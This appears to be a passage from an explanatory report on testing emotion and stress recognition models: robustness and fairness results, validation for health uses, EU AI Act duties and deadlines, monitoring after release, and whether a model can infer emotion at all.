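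On a simulated poor phone line, 76% of valence predictions stay the same, but a buyer can't tell from this figure how many were right. The averages also hide the effect of the worst noises. Across all background noise, 88% of valence predictions stay the same, but with coughs and sneezes only about 70% of predictions do.

UAR ranges from 0.61 for Spanish to 0.89 for Bengali and French. audEERING treats the results as a good sign that the model works across cultures, but warns that the recordings differ in how natural they are. Spanish is the only one of the eight languages not listed as a training language. Its low score might therefore be the best guide to how the model would do in an unfamiliar language, but one language isn't enough to be sure.

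The scores for women and men each differ from the score for the whole test set by up to 0.06. If the test set has equal numbers of women and men and one group scores 0.06 below the whole, the other scores about 0.06 above it, so the gap between them could be 0.12.

A buyer can ask for the missing results or, better, run the product on recordings from its own users. The company's staff ran the published tests, using a framework that several of them had helped to write. An independent test would be stronger evidence, although in-house testing is normal for a white paper and doesn't make the numbers wrong.

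### Validation for health uses

A product that affects someone's care needs evidence at three stages, which Kwon and colleagues call technical verification, analytical validation and clinical validation.

| Stage | What it establishes | Example for a wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The sensor measures the physical signal correctly | Connect the electrodes to a one-megaohm resistor and check that the reading is 1 µS |
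| Analytical validation | The software turns the signal into the right measurement | Compare the heart rate with an electrocardiogram while people rest and walk |
| Clinical validation | The measurement reflects a meaningful health state in the intended patients | Compare the stress score with a clinical assessment of the people who will use it |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. In a case study of seven nursing shifts that Kwon and colleagues cite, heart-rate monitoring classified 87% of the nurses' time as active, while accelerometers classified only 27%. Both devices may have measured their signals correctly. The results differ because one device measures heart rate and the other measures movement, and neither signal is the same as stress.

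Clinical validation applies to a specific context of use, meaning the people, the setting and the action taken on the output. For hospital staff, Kwon and colleagues require that the signal keep its meaning during walking, lifting and long shifts, and amid alarms, interruptions and conflict. They also require that the output have a plausible use, such as a change in staffing. By this standard, their good result on WESAD shows only that a wristband can detect a strong laboratory stressor.

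Even a clinically valid measurement may not improve anyone's health. For example, a detector could correctly identify exhausted nurses on a ward that has nobody to replace them. Showing a benefit requires a trial of the whole system, including how people respond to the alerts.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so a system that analyses only text is outside the definition. Recital 18 of the Act also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, which covers many drowsiness monitors for drivers. The recital doesn't list stress as either an emotion or a physical state, so the developers of a stress app need legal advice, and the safe assumption is that the Act applies.

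In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the duties. The dates given here are as of December 2026.

| Rule | Main effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | No sale or use of emotion inference there, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency | Deployers must tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them | 2 August 2026 |
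| High-risk duties, uses listed in Annex III | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, regulated products in Annex I | Similar duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers both selling a system for these settings and using it there. An employer therefore can't avoid the ban by monitoring staff with a consumer app. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, general monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify as a medical or safety reason, so a hospital that tracked its nurses' stress would probably break the law even with an accurate detector. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a use outside the ban can still be unlawful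 under data-protection law.

Under transparency rules that already apply, a company that uses emotion recognition on callers has to tell them. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In July the European Commission approved the text of guidelines on the rules, with formal adoption to follow once translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

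The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition outside work and education as a high-risk use. The Act exempts systems that pose little risk, but the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Profiling includes automatically assessing someone's health or behaviour, so the stress app would have trouble qualifying for the exemption.

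Article 15 is the most relevant to stress testing. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. They must also address feedback loops in systems that keep learning, where biased outputs become training data. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so a 5-point fall in recall is not automatically lawful or unlawful.

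Harmonised standards should eventually give more detail, and a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the others still in development. The delay matters especially for emotion recognition because Article 43 lets providers of these systems assess their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards or official specifications. Otherwise an outside body must do the assessment.

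Derington and colleagues built their speech tests for uses with little or no risk, so they left out deliberate attacks. A provider of a high-risk system would have to add tests for these attacks.

The European Union's amendment also affects group testing, because it lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Age and sex aren't in the specially protected categories, so comparing results by age or sex is legally simpler.

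A system already on the market before the high-risk duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives developers a reason to avoid improving an old model. A team that replaces its recogniser in 2028 may have to meet all the high-risk duties at once, so it should keep test records from the start.

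**The United States** has no comparable general law on emotion recognition. Illinois requires notice and written consent before a company collects face geometry or voiceprints. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading accuracy claims. The Food and Drug Administration generally leaves alone low-risk wellness products, such as apps that help people manage stress, but a claim to diagnose or treat an anxiety disorder can make the same app a medical device.

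### Monitoring after release

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Emotion models are difficult to monitor because ordinary use produces no labels, but a team can still track several things every week.

| Weekly measure | Possible causes of a change |
|---|---|
| Share of windows with poor contact or loud noise | New strap, new season, different users |
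| How often each sensor is missing | Withdrawn permission, failed phone update |
| Coverage, by device and country | Quality filter rejecting signals from a new device |
| Share of decisions "stressed", and their confidence | Changed signals, or more real stress |
| Share of offers that wearers dismiss or mark as needless | More errors, or less patience with the app |

To measure a change in predictions, the team can use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Derington and colleagues use to compare predictions with labels. If p and q are the shares in each bin before and after, and m is their average,

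distance = √[½ × sum of p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q/m)]

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Derington and colleagues set an example limit of 0.2 for their tests.

That limit would be far too loose for monitoring confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips with and without noise, accuracy fell by 20 points, but the distance between the two sets of confidences was only 0.11. The team should base its limits on how much each measure usually varies from week to week. With 20 measures and limits at three standard deviations, chance alone would cause about three alarms a year if the measures are normally distributed.

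A large change doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, because more people may really be stressed during exams or after bad news. The team needs new labels to tell which has happened. If 2,000 wearers each answer one randomly timed question a day, they provide 14,000 answers a week, about 1,300 of them from stressed moments. That is enough to estimate recall to within about 3 percentage points, assuming that people who ignore the question resemble those who answer.

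Some changes call for a new stress test without waiting for an alarm:

- a retrained model, or a new cut-off, speech recogniser or quality filter;
- new wristband firmware, or a phone update that changes how the microphone suppresses noise;
- a new device, language, country or age group;
- a new action based on the same prediction.

The team doesn't have to repeat every test after each change. For instance, new microphone software requires the audio and combined tests, but not the test in a dim room. A new action requires the policy tests even if the model is unchanged.

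The release report should also set the conditions for withdrawal, because they are harder to agree on once a product has paying customers. For the stress app, the team might switch off all offers if the app acts on a frozen signal, if an offer puts someone in danger, or if the whole interval for needless offers lies above two a day for two weeks in a row. If only one phone model is affected, switching off offers on that model is enough. A named person needs the authority to switch off offers without a meeting. Returning to the previous version is safe only if it still works with the current firmware, so the team should test that.

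### Can a model infer emotion at all?

Some researchers object that all this testing assumes the labels are valid measures of emotion. They argue that no fixed expression or bodily pattern corresponds to anger or sadness, so a model can predict its labels accurately and still not detect emotion. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues found that how people express an emotion varies substantially between cultures, situations and individuals, and that similar facial movements can express different emotions. Recital 44 of the AI Act lists related concerns, including limited reliability and a lack of specificity.

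Arithmetic shows how strong the objection is. Suppose people are angry 5% of the time, and scowl in 40% of their angry moments and 5% of other moments. In 1,000 moments, they scowl in 20 of the 50 angry ones and in about 48 of the 950 others. A model that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be right in only about 30% of those reports. Making it more robust to blur or darkness wouldn't help, because it already detects every scowl.

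One reply is to claim only that a model recognises how people sound. audEERING describes its categories as vocal expression and bases its training labels on how listeners perceive speech, so a model can be right that someone sounds angry even if they aren't. This narrower claim can be tested, but it rules out many products. A call centre might use such a model to find conversations that sound tense, but an insurer couldn't use it to decide whether a claimant was upset. The company also cites Darwin for the view that people in all cultures recognise anger, happiness and sadness. Even if that is true of clear expressions, it doesn't show that sad people usually sound sad.

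Another reply is that bodily signals do carry some information about a person's state. The heart-rate matching by Kwon and colleagues is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that these signals can't reveal anything. But the matching worked only for WESAD's strong laboratory stressor, and not for the nurses.

A third reply is that a product can be useful without identifying an emotion. The stress app only needs to pick moments when a breathing exercise would be welcome or would help, whether or not its wearer is stressed in any deep sense. A randomised trial can measure both outcomes. The team could also train the model on them and no longer label its output as stress.

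The third reply works for the app because the wearer benefits from a right answer and can dismiss a wrong one. It doesn't work for a system that judges applicants, suspects or employees, who can't easily prove what they felt. For those uses, the objection is decisive unless the developer can show that the output matches what the developer claims it measures for the people and setting concerned.
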